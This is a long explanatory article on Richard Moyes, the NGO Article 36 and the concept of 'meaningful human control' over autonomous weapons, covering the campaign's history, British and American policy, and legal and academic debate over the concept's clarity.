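# Richard Moyes and meaningful human control over autonomous weapons

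## Richard Moyes, Article 36 and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Richard Moyes is a UK campaigner and policy specialist on the law of weapons. He is a director of Article 36, a small non-governmental organisation (NGO) that he co-founded in 2011. He has spent more than a decade working for an international treaty on autonomous weapons. Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about these weapons in 2013, to name the minimum human control over each attack needed for the use of a weapon to be acceptable.

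An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that uses sensors to determine where and when to apply force after a person has activated it. In June 2023, Moyes gave a House of Lords committee the example of missile defence (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A commander switches the system on, its radar monitors an area of sky, and the system fires when a radar signature matches a pattern stored on board, known as a target profile. Nobody chooses which missile to hit or when to fire, yet Moyes regards such a system as effectively controlled and does not want it banned. He was more worried about loitering munitions such as the HAROP, which can fly over an area for a long time looking for anything that fits its profile. The user becomes less able to predict what the weapon will do as the area grows, the time lengthens and the profile becomes more complex.

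Artificial intelligence is not part of this definition. Moyes is concerned about it when it produces target profiles that an operator cannot understand or that keep changing after the operator starts using the weapon.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and includes the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols, places its duties on people. A human commander, for example, must judge whether an attack's civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the NGO takes its name, obliges each state to carry out a weapons review, its own check that a new weapon is lawful. Few states seem to do this. Lord Browne of Ladyton told the same committee that about eight of some 174 states appeared to carry out reviews, while the roboticist Noel Sharkey put the number at about twelve. Moyes supports reviews but considers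 them insufficient, because they test a weapon only against existing law and because states often keep them secret, so no shared standard develops.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. A single objection could have blocked even the November 2013 agreement to start the talks, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning*.

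### From mine clearance to Article 36

Moyes began his career in the field with the Mines Advisory Group, a UK NGO. He set up and managed projects there to dispose of unexploded ordnance, according to his biography on the site of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). *Richard Moyes*, a profile on the career-listing site The Org, dates his time there from 1995 to 2004, the last part as programme manager for Sri Lanka. It lists him as director of policy at Landmine Action, later renamed Action on Armed Violence, from 2005 to 2010.

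In those years he also co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition, the NGO alliance behind the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets, some of which do not explode at first and kill civilians long afterwards. According to openDemocracy's *Richard Moyes*, he led the coalition's strategy and negotiations on definitions. This work was central because a weapons treaty's definitions determine which weapons a state must give up.

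Moyes launched Article 36 in 2011 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the same coalition. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing in Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* (2012), thought it filled a gap, because campaigns against particular weapons competed for money and attention and had few links with one another. An NGO that worked on many weapons, and whose staff knew people at Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and the UN, could connect them.

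Moyes was managing partner of Article 36 in 2013 and still in 2016, and managing director when he gave evidence to the Lords in 2023. He is now listed as "a Director" on the organisation's staff page. According to that page, he holds an honorary fellowship at the University of Exeter, sits on the UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel and played a key role in developing the nuclear ban treaty. He also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition of NGOs on autonomous weapons, "through to 2024", according to the same page, and he told the Lords in 2023 that he was its coordinator. The coalition has had an executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, since January 2025, according to its *About Us* page.

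Article 36 takes money from governments as well as foundations. Its listed funders include the foreign ministries of Austria, Ireland and Norway, a UK government arms-control centre, the Canadian defence department and the AI company DeepMind. It says its work is independent of all of them.

### The humanitarian disarmament model

Moyes approached autonomous weapons with a method he had already used on cluster munitions. Its practitioners call it humanitarian disarmament, which Harvard Law School (2022) defines as an effort to prevent and remedy the human suffering that problematic weapons cause, chiefly by developing international norms. It began in the mid-1990s with the NGO campaign that led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

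The method starts from harm to people. Moyes and Nash (2012) observed that a government worries about a new medicine because its own citizens will take it, but expects the victims of its weapons to live in other countries. NGOs try to represent those victims and collect evidence of what happens to them, work that states have often neglected. Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012), in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, point out that the UK had repeatedly given assurances that it carefully weighed the civilian risks of cluster munitions, but in 2005 could not produce any data of its own on their humanitarian impact.

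The next step is a coalition, first of NGOs and then of NGOs with willing governments. The Cluster Munition Coalition had around 400 member organisations in some 100 countries. Moyes and Nash wanted such coalitions to meet outside bodies like the CCW, where a state with no interest in reform can block it, and to put a strong standard ahead of universal membership. They acknowledged that a separate process needs a great deal of money, time and energy, and that it is hard to start one while the standing UN meetings fill diplomats' calendars.

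The coalition then works to stigmatise the weapon, so that any state wishing to keep it has to justify itself. Rappert and colleagues describe how negotiators in the cluster munition talks demanded arguments for which munitions to allow, rather than asking, as was usual, which to restrict. One such argument was that bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism were safe enough to keep. Norwegian People's Aid and a Norwegian defence research institute studied how reliably one of these bomblets, the M-85, worked in the field, and their report helped policymakers decide whether to accept that argument.

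The last step is a treaty, with or without the major military powers. Moyes explained the reasoning in a mid-2017 podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. More than a hundred states were then completing the text of a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear-armed states was likely to sign. Moyes said the treaty's supporters had accepted this from the beginning and should not expect sudden disarmament. The treaty would change the legal and political background against which those states defend their arsenals, and he expected that to alter the arguments over time, and then the decisions. He also stressed that weapons "don't prohibit themselves" and that any ban takes a great deal of organised work.

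His fellow guest, Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, described one way a treaty can affect those who have not joined it. The cluster munition convention forbids states to assist in producing the weapons, and NGOs and some governments read "assist" to include investment. PAX published the names of investors year after year, and one defence company eventually said it would stop making cluster munitions because of trouble with its financiers. This is a campaigner's account of one company, and it is weaker evidence about governments, which do not depend on banks in the same way.

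### Banning weapons before their use

Autonomous weapons fit this model badly in two respects. The model's first step requires evidence of harm, and there was almost none when the campaign began. Rappert and colleagues had noted in 2012 that data on landmines and cluster munitions became effective only after the weapons had been widely used and had caused many civilian casualties. Struyk said in the podcast that the lack of evidence made the subject harder for her as a campaigner, because she was used to visiting places where people had suffered from a weapon and working with the survivors.

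The other difficulty is that powerful states want these weapons. At the campaign's founding conference, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told delegates that they had to stop a new method of warfare, not just a single weapon, and that the US and UK saw ever-greater autonomy as the future (Wareham 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

Campaigners answer with precedents. In her *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013), Maya Brehm of Article 36 said that states banned exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding laser weapons in 1995 before there was "a stream of victims". Moyes also cited the laser ban in the podcast. These precedents show that states can act early, but both concern narrow types of weapon, and armies lost far less by giving them up than they might by giving up autonomy.

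Moyes's better argument is that it is easier for states to keep refraining from using weapons that target people autonomously than to pull back once they have adopted the systems and invested in them. He told the Lords that sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people autonomously, although nobody was using them in that mode, and that states had long possessed such technology and had mostly chosen not to use it. Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked whether he would still ban a gun that killed invading troops on that border if North Korea built an identical one. "Yes, I think so," Moyes replied. He granted that there was a military case for such weapons, and said it was much the same as the case for anti-personnel mines. He feared that a machine applying force to everyone within a zone would put the burden on civilians to stay out.

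This argument is now weaker for some weapons. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, published in winter 2025 by Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organisation that belongs to the campaign, reports that loitering munitions able to identify and strike targets autonomously have already appeared in battle. It adds that few states are prepared to ban what they increasingly see as the future of war. In June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airbases. People chose the targets, but a drone that had locked on could finish the strike even if its operator lost contact. The period before adoption is therefore ending for weapons that target vehicles or installations. The argument remains stronger for weapons that target people, which, according to Moyes in 2023, no state had generally adopted.

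The podcast's host asked both guests about the objection that autonomous weapons might spare civilians by making better decisions than soldiers do. Moyes replied that armed forces that defend their weapons have rarely taken the lead in publishing data on whom those weapons killed, so their promises deserve scepticism. He also thinks the idea that people divide neatly into those who deserve force and those who do not is partly an illusion, and that a state that writes such categories into software turns killing into a kind of bureaucracy. He argued that violence needs to stay "messy to some extent" if societies are to keep recognising it as a moral failing. This is a case against autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. It does not show that they would kill more, and it will not persuade a reader who cares only about the number of deaths.

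### How the campaign began

Academics raised the issue before any NGO campaigned on it. Sharkey and three colleagues founded ICRAC in 2009 to press for limits on military robots. Sharkey later compared the experience to "shouting down a wind tunnel".

In March 2012 Article 36 called for a ban on autonomous armed robots, which Bolton, Nash and Moyes justified in *Ban autonomous armed robots* by comparing them with landmines. A mine responds with force to the pressure of a foot, and an armed robot to a shape on an infra-red sensor. They objected to both as automated violent responses to a signal, or "killing by machine". They wanted a red line against fully autonomous targeting in everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems, though they accepted that missile defence might need separate consideration. Moyes's position has since become more selective. By May 2024 Article 36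 was proposing to ban systems that target people and to combine prohibitions with positive obligations for the rest (Article 36, 2024).

Article 36 describes itself as the first NGO to make the call, and Carpenter, an outside observer, agrees. Human Rights Watch, a larger organisation, turned the call into a campaign. In October 2012 it invited a dozen activists from a handful of NGOs to discuss the problem, as its advocacy director Mary Wareham recounts in *Passing the Baton*. Representatives of seven groups met in New York on 19 October and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The groups were Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences and IKV Pax Christi, now PAX.

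A month later Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case for a ban and the first detailed NGO report on the subject. Within days the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. Carpenter, writing again in Duck of Minerva, called the report a watershed. Her own research had found that a weapons campaign's prominence depended most on whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross were involved. On that view, Human Rights Watch's involvement mattered more than Article 36's having taken up the issue months earlier.

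Human Rights Watch supplied the campaign's coordinator, Wareham, who held the post until March 2021. Article 36 sat on the steering committee, hosted the public launch in London on 23 April 2013 and published a critique of UK policy the same day. In its launch statement, reproduced in Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign demanded a treaty and national laws to outlaw fully autonomous weapons in advance, from development through to use. The statement listed Nash among the principal spokespersons and Moyes among the technical experts.

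The day before the launch, about 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs met at Amnesty International's centre in London. Wareham's record of the day includes Moyes's report from the workshop on technical questions. Everyone agreed that people must keep control over attacks, but they found it harder to decide where to draw the line, and worried that any line would seem to approve whatever it permitted. Systems that shoot down missiles aimed at ships seemed acceptable even though they were highly autonomous. Having a person involved also did not guarantee much human control. If a person simply presses a fire button whenever a red light comes on, Moyes said, it is difficult to claim that the person is adding much to the process.

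## The papers that defined meaningful human control, 2013 to 2016

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of UK policy published on the day of the campaign's London launch, set out what meaningful human control would require. The paper names no author, so its positions are the organisation's. Moyes wrote about the idea under his own name in April 2016, in a background paper to his remarks at a UN meeting and in another co-written with Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University.

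### A gap in British policy

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had taken a different position in a 2011 doctrine note. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. This would be "entirely legal", it said, provided the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and met the rules of engagement.

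In its paper, Article 36 welcomed the minister's promise but used the note to show that the promise had no settled meaning. Somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a minister could describe even the aircraft in the note as under human control. Article 36 asked the government to explain how much control it meant, and over what.

Article 36 also objected to the note's view of the law. The ministry thought that proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, would be difficult for a machine to "solve", but expected the necessary artificial intelligence in less than 15 years. Article 36 replied that the rule has no such solution, because nobody can state the exact point at which expected harm becomes excessive. The law therefore relies on a person's moral judgment, and its authority comes from people choosing to comply when they could do otherwise. Better software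 would not answer this objection, because it concerns who makes the judgment.

The paper then gave three requirements for meaningful human control over an individual attack, and left the list open:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, the reason an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.
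- **Action.** A human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for what happens.

A single attack may include several target objects, but according to the paper, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration of target, context and effects.

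In 2013, some weapons, such as anti-missile guns on warships, already chose their own targets. The usual defence is that the operator understands the sensor and controls where or for how long it works. Article 36 complained that the doctrine note gave no guidance on setting those limits. Moyes later made those limits central to his argument.

The paper argued that the government should support a treaty whichever way it read existing law. If the law already ruled out fully autonomous attacks, a treaty would make that explicit, and if the law allowed them, as it did according to the doctrine note, a treaty was needed even more. This argument works well against a state that has renounced such weapons, as the UK had, but it doesn't address the possibility that such a state might still refuse for fear that the treaty's wording would also cover systems it wants to keep.

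### British policy since 2013

For several years the UK's promise relied on a demanding definition of an autonomous system, which had to be capable of understanding "higher-level intent" and of deciding a course of action without human oversight. Professor Christian Enemark pointed out in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to the Lords committee, that this seemed to cover only weapons run by highly sophisticated future AI. The government gave up little by renouncing them. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* had made a similar complaint in April 2016 and contrasted the promise with Taranis, an experimental British drone whose tests included finding and engaging targets autonomously.

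The ministry dropped the definition in June 2022. Its new policy treated weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" as unacceptable. Members of the UK campaign responded in UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a statement that Article 36 also published. They welcomed the end of the old definition, but the policy did not mention limits on a weapon's area or duration, or the user's understanding of what would trigger it. They wrote that without such detail the new phrase "could mean almost anything".

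In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, from April 2023, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 considered the British phrase similar in content to meaningful human control and asked the government to say what it covered. Among other things, she asked whether it would be acceptable for users to know what a weapon is supposed to target but not which physical characteristics it will recognise, as can happen when machine learning has produced the target profile.

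Moyes was more conciliatory when he appeared before the committee two months later. He said he did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials", according to the UK Parliament transcript, and he praised the civil servants' work. But he disagreed with them about whether the standard should become international law, and he saw no political leadership on the subject.

The wording has outlasted a change of government. In February 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard extended it to any system that supports targeting, and added that people could not delegate accountability for the use of force to machines (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). In April he ruled out developing or using autonomous capabilities without such involvement (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026). The extension to targeting support affects systems such as the Digital Targeting Web, a set of connected British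 systems meant to speed up decisions on targets. Its first parts were due in 2026, according to POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology. Drone Wars UK, a research and advocacy group, told Computer Weekly that the ministry's claims about AI weapons were "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

The government's position on new law has hardly changed. In October 2026, a Conservative MP asked how the UK was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's reply, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), listed a UN resolution, an international process on responsible military AI and work with NATO, but did not mention a treaty.

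### Two premises and four elements

Moyes wrote his 2016 papers for a wider audience, the diplomats at that April's CCW meeting in Geneva. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, which Article 36 published, he began from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not substantively in control. He had made the second point at the campaign's 2013 conference with his red light example.

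Together, the premises require substantial human control. Moyes used "meaningful" for that threshold and left states to negotiate where it lies, which has drawn the complaint that the word is vague. The first premise reports a widespread opinion without arguing for it, but Moyes's reading of the law gives governments that do not share the opinion another reason to accept the conclusion.

He then named four elements that increase or reduce control. They keep the three requirements of 2013 and add one about the machine itself.

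The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. A reliable weapon seldom fails and is designed to avoid harmful outcomes when it does. A transparent weapon is one that the people who use it in practice can understand.

The weapon's user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and where it will be used. Moyes thought predictability depends mostly on how a weapon interacts with its surroundings, so the same weapon may be predictable in one place but not in another.

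Meaningful human control requires timely human judgment and action, with the potential to intervene in time. The 2013 paper had required human action to start an attack. Moyes added that a person may need to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long time, because the information behind the original decision goes out of date.

The last element is accountability to a certain standard. It covers both the commander and the wider organisation that makes and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

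These are matters of degree, and Moyes gave no figure or cut-off for any of them. A weapons designer could not tell from his paper whether a given system passes, but a designer or diplomat could use the elements to decide which questions to ask.

The joint paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, uses the same premises and elements but is more permissive on one point. Roff and Moyes accepted that, for systems that work faster than people can react, the intervention might come from another system or process. "Timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days. An automatic cut-out could therefore count towards human control, provided that identifiable people remained answerable for it.

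Their main addition was to spread control over three stages. Before a conflict, control depends on design, development, purchasing and training. During the conflict, it depends on a commander who weighs what the weapon is likely to do in a particular place against the risk of unwanted results. Afterwards, it depends on procedures for holding people responsible. A failure at one stage weakens control at the others. For example, a commander cannot predict the behaviour of a weapon that was not designed to be predictable.

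Roff and Moyes doubted that engineers would take care of the first layer unprompted. They agreed that scientists can restrain themselves, citing the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s. But designers of autonomous weapons had no agreed standard of human control to build to, and Roff and Moyes thought it might be unreasonable to expect one to appear without outside pressure.

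### The argument about "attacks"

Both papers argue from the premise that international humanitarian law addresses people. Moyes thought it confused to ask, as diplomats often do, whether an autonomous weapon could "follow the law". A weapon programmed to strike the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle carries out a process that a commander has anticipated. It does not apply a legal rule, and the commander must judge whether the attack is lawful.

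Additional Protocol I sets out what commanders must judge for each attack. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must direct it at a specific military objective that offers a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. They must verify the objective, choose suitable means, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Moyes inferred that a machine may not move from one attack to another without a new human judgment, and may not set its own objectives. In his view, a programmer cannot make these judgments beforehand because the rules require a decision on each case.

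An attack can involve many strikes on many objects, and the law sets no maximum area or duration for it. Moyes gave the example of a weapon that strikes each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles. One decision to attack them all may be reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about. But the more widely the vehicles are scattered, the less the commander knows about what surrounds each one, and at some point, which the law does not specify, the decision no longer amounts to a legal assessment.

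Autonomy makes the problem pressing because it lets one decision cover strikes far apart in space and time. A state could call a long search across a whole region a single attack, have one officer approve it and claim that a human had judged it. This would move the judgment from the tactical level, where people deal with particular targets, to the operational or strategic level. An officer there might find the whole operation acceptable on its broad expected results even though some of its strikes were unlawful. Roff and Moyes therefore insisted that control has to exist at the tactical level and that an order from higher up cannot replace it.

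There is some tension between Moyes's claims that existing law already requires human judgment over each attack and that existing law is not enough. He could hold both because the law firmly requires that judgment but is flexible about what counts as one attack. The weakest step in his argument is the one about programming. A defender of autonomous weapons can agree that a human must judge each attack and reply that a commander does so by choosing a well-tested weapon for a known area. Moyes came close to this position himself when he accepted missile defence, and he conceded that the law does not straightforwardly impose a very narrow limit on what such weapons may do. He still has a strong case that somebody needs to limit how much one decision can cover.

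### Why area and duration matter

Moyes argued that, in equally complex environments, letting a weapon operate independently over a larger area and for a longer time necessarily reduces human control. The following calculation illustrates the point, though it is not his and the figures are invented.

Suppose that civilian objects which a weapon would mistake for its target appear at an average rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number in a search is that rate multiplied by the area and the time:

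- 10 square kilometres for half an hour: 0.02 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.1
- 200 square kilometres for six hours: 0.02 × 200 × 6 = 24

The weapon and its software are the same in both searches, but the second covers 20 times the area and lasts 12 times as long, so the expected number of lookalikes is 240 times higher. If the lookalikes appear independently of one another, the first search has roughly a one in ten chance of encountering any, while the second is almost certain to encounter some.

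The commander of the larger search could forecast the total quite well, since it would usually fall between about 14 and 34. But the commander could not tell from the forecast where or when each object would appear, or who would be near it. Moyes feared that broad judgments like this would replace specific ones.

The example assumes a constant rate, which makes the longer search look more predictable than it would be. In practice, people and vehicles enter and leave an area unexpectedly, and Moyes added that the commander's aims may change after the weapon is launched. The rate also differs between environments. At sea it might be a hundred times lower, so the large search would encounter only 0.24 lookalikes on average. Moyes also accepted that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land. A single limit in square kilometres would therefore be too strict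 in some places and too loose in others.

### Accountability needs control

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of an "accountability gap", in which a machine kills unlawfully and nobody can properly be held responsible. Roff and Moyes thought much of the problem came from treating the weapon as an agent. If it is a tool, responsibility naturally falls on the person who used it, but only if that person was really in control.

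They supported this with the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander who orders a crime is responsible for it. A commander who negligently fails to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates is also responsible, but only if he or she had "effective control" over those subordinates. Blaming commanders for things outside their control would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault. A rule requiring control over each attack would therefore also identify who should be held responsible for it.

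The doctrine of command responsibility applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy, because it deals with subordinates who commit crimes, and a tool can't be a subordinate or commit a crime. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that existing law might not be enough, and suggested refining commanders' duties through notions such as recklessness or dereliction of duty. Roff had elsewhere compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines, whose handlers can be at fault for training them badly. The analogy with command responsibility still supports the general point that the law tends not to blame people for what they could not control.

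### Whether existing law and weapons reviews are enough

The UK government put the opposing view in a Commons debate on 17 June 2013 (Hansard, 2013). The Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt said that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were "sufficiently robust" to regulate autonomous weapons. He agreed that robots would not be able to meet the requirements of humanitarian law, and concluded that the law already prevented their development. Paul Flynn, a Labour MP, asked how autonomous weapons differed from existing naval weapons that worked without human intervention once someone had set the parameters. Burt answered that setting the parameters was the human element.

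Burt explains why a ship's missile defence is acceptable, but not how wide the parameters may be. His confidence in the law also conflicts with the doctrine note, since the ministry had thought the same law could permit an aircraft to fire based on data from its own sensors. Two parts of one government had read the existing rules in opposite ways, which supports Moyes's claim that the rules leave too much open.

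The view that existing law suffices has better support than Burt gave it. Additional Protocol I already classes a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. That limits how broadly a state can define a single attack where civilians are concentrated. The rule is less useful in open country or at sea, and it does not limit how long a weapon may search. Moyes himself told the Lords in 2023 that his proposed rules on use, except for a ban on targeting people, could be seen as "simply enabling what the law already says". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to write the limits down.

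Supporters of existing law usually rely on weapons reviews to apply it. Moyes objected in 2016 that a review measures a weapon against legal terms whose meaning the weapon may itself change. If autonomous weapons lead states to accept ever larger "attacks", each new weapon faces an easier test. In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2023, he said that reviews did not test whether users understand the weapon well enough or whether they can limit the area and duration of its use tightly enough.

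Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), which names no author, proposed combining the two approaches. States would first accept a legal duty to ensure human control, then apply it through their weapons reviews. Reviewers would ask, for example, whether a commander could change a weapon's settings or switch it off after launch, and would require a weapon with a broad target profile to operate in a smaller area and for a shorter time. They would also have to look beyond the physical weapon. An armed drone that had passed review under direct human control would need a new review if its owners reconfigured it to take firing instructions from a separate computer.

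## The dispute over whether the concept is clear enough to be law

By 2016, "meaningful human control" had become almost the only point of agreement in the debate on autonomous weapons. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, observed that states, supporters of a ban and sceptics all endorsed the principle but did not agree on what it required. One state might want a person to approve each of a weapon's actions. Another might accept a person who can veto them, and a third might consider the original programming sufficient control, an interpretation under which the phrase would restrict almost nothing.

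### The complaint that "meaningful" is vague

Several states told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the concept was "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chair's report, which Crootof quotes. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had already raised a related problem in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over individual attacks, but many people used the phrase without mentioning individual attacks, so it was unclear whether they meant control over an attack, a weapon or only some of its functions.

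Moyes replied in the background paper that Article 36 published in April 2016 that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" all leave open the same question of what human control must consist of. He suspected that some of the objections came from diplomats' unease about a phrase that states had not invented. He preferred "meaningful" because it is broad and comes from a general principle, whereas "appropriate" depends on the context and "effective" or "sufficient" on the outcome. The word also suggests human meaning rather than something bureaucratic or technical. But he didn't want an argument over adjectives to delay work on the content. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise told the UN talks that the specific term mattered less than the meaning behind it (Scharre 2017).

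This is a good answer to people who dislike the adjective, but it leaves the phrase without settled content. Moyes accepted that and described the phrase as "a space for discussion and negotiation". In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* (2024), Heather Roff, his co-author in 2016, recalled that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to the negotiating table. This is her account of private remarks, but it is consistent with what he published.

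A phrase that governments can read in different ways is useful in negotiations, but a commander, a weapons reviewer and a court need to reach roughly the same answer when they apply a legal rule. This difference is less sharp in the law of war, which already relies on open terms. UNIDIR noted that law-of-war treaties do not define "unnecessary suffering" or "indiscriminate effects". Crootof considered vagueness a possible strength, because states can agree on a principle first and work out its meaning through practice, and because open wording can adapt to new technology.

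Her own example shows the limits of this approach. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were already illegal under the general rule against inherently indiscriminate weapons. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The dispute continued until the 1997 treaty, which named the weapon, settled it for the states that joined. Meaningful human control could probably work as law in the same way, with specific rules beneath a general principle. Moyes's four elements (the technology, the user's information, timely judgment and accountability) say what such rules should cover but not how strict they should be. In 2020 the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) were still asking "what type and degree of human control is required in practice" (SIPRI 2020).

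### The American formula

The United States has its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is in force unless the Pentagon has since replaced it under an order described below. The U.S. phrase is no clearer than Moyes's. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the U.S. phrase has lacked a clear definition.

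The American phrase may, however, permit more than Moyes's, because it applies to the use of force in general rather than to each attack. One officer's approval of a long search could satisfy it, even if the weapon then carried out what Moyes would regard as many separate attacks. Judgment can also end at launch, whereas control suggests some continuing ability to affect what happens. The directive does not ban any type of weapon, and only determines which systems need an extra review before development, as Lawfare, a site on national security law, explains.

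The procedures behind the phrase are more demanding than its wording. In a letter to the defense secretary, Arizona senator Ruben Gallego describes the directive as keeping weapons within geographic limits and ensuring that people can terminate their operation (Gallego 2026). Moyes wants similar limits, but the Pentagon sets its own and can change them.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had 90 days, until early September. Gallego feared that a quick revision would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reported that the update was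 still pending in late July and added that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of policy. They are technically able to operate with full autonomy, so a policy change could be enough to let them do so.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put the American phrase into law. Its draft defense bill, finished on 10 June, would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, revert safely to manual control, give their controllers adequate data and keep records of how they selected targets. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The committee has dealt with a vague phrase much as Moyes recommended, by listing the elements of control, but in support of a policy he opposes.

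In a December 2016 paper for CCW delegates, Roff argued that the two phrases amount to the same thing, because the US Law of War Manual also places the duties to distinguish civilians and avoid excessive harm on people, not weapons. Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* (2016) emphasised her paper's point that, if commanders must make these judgments themselves, the law seriously limits where they can use autonomous weapons and rules out systems that learn, because a commander could not know their likely effects.

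In 2024 Roff emphasised instead that control had always meant "processes and rules", not physical control of a weapon. She thought a combat aircraft that chose and attacked targets by itself could satisfy either phrase. Her two accounts are compatible, but the phrases are equivalent only if both sides read the law equally strictly. The directive bans no type of weapon, so it does not go as far as her 2016 conclusion about learning systems. The UN draft now uses both nouns, "judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch (2025) described this wording as a related concept.

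### A standard that existing weapons can meet

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for CNAS, tried to define the concept by looking at how armed forces already use weapons. Scharre knew the American policy from the inside, having led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to the introduction to Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The primer gives three components:

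- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre warned against any definition that would exclude weapons people already use without controversy. Their example was a 2014 statement by ICRAC, the roboticists' group, which required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to stop an attack quickly. Someone who fires a catapult has no such awareness and cannot call back the stone. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers but still makes an informed decision. At least 30 countries also had defensive systems that could fire at missiles, rockets or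 aircraft without a person approving each target.

The warning does little to weaken Moyes's version. In 2013 Article 36 asked for "adequate" information, a standard Horowitz and Scharre preferred to ICRAC's "full" awareness. Moyes also accepts missile defence and does not require a way to stop every projectile.

The primer does, however, raise a question that Moyes needs to answer. If an autonomous weapon can meet every existing rule, what does meaningful human control add? Horowitz and Scharre suggested accountability, moral responsibility and a safeguard against malfunction, since a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly shot down two coalition aircraft and killed their pilots. Moyes also answers that existing rules do not specify how large an attack may be. The primer doesn't solve that problem, because a commander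 might make an informed decision to launch a very broad search.

Using accepted weapons as the baseline is also dangerous. Many armed forces regarded cluster munitions as ordinary weapons until campaigners, including Moyes, persuaded states to ban them. A definition that treated every existing weapon as acceptable would not have helped those campaigners.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey of ICRAC proposed a scale of human supervisory control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, use it in a slightly modified form:

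1. A person selects the target and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement after the planning or activation stage.

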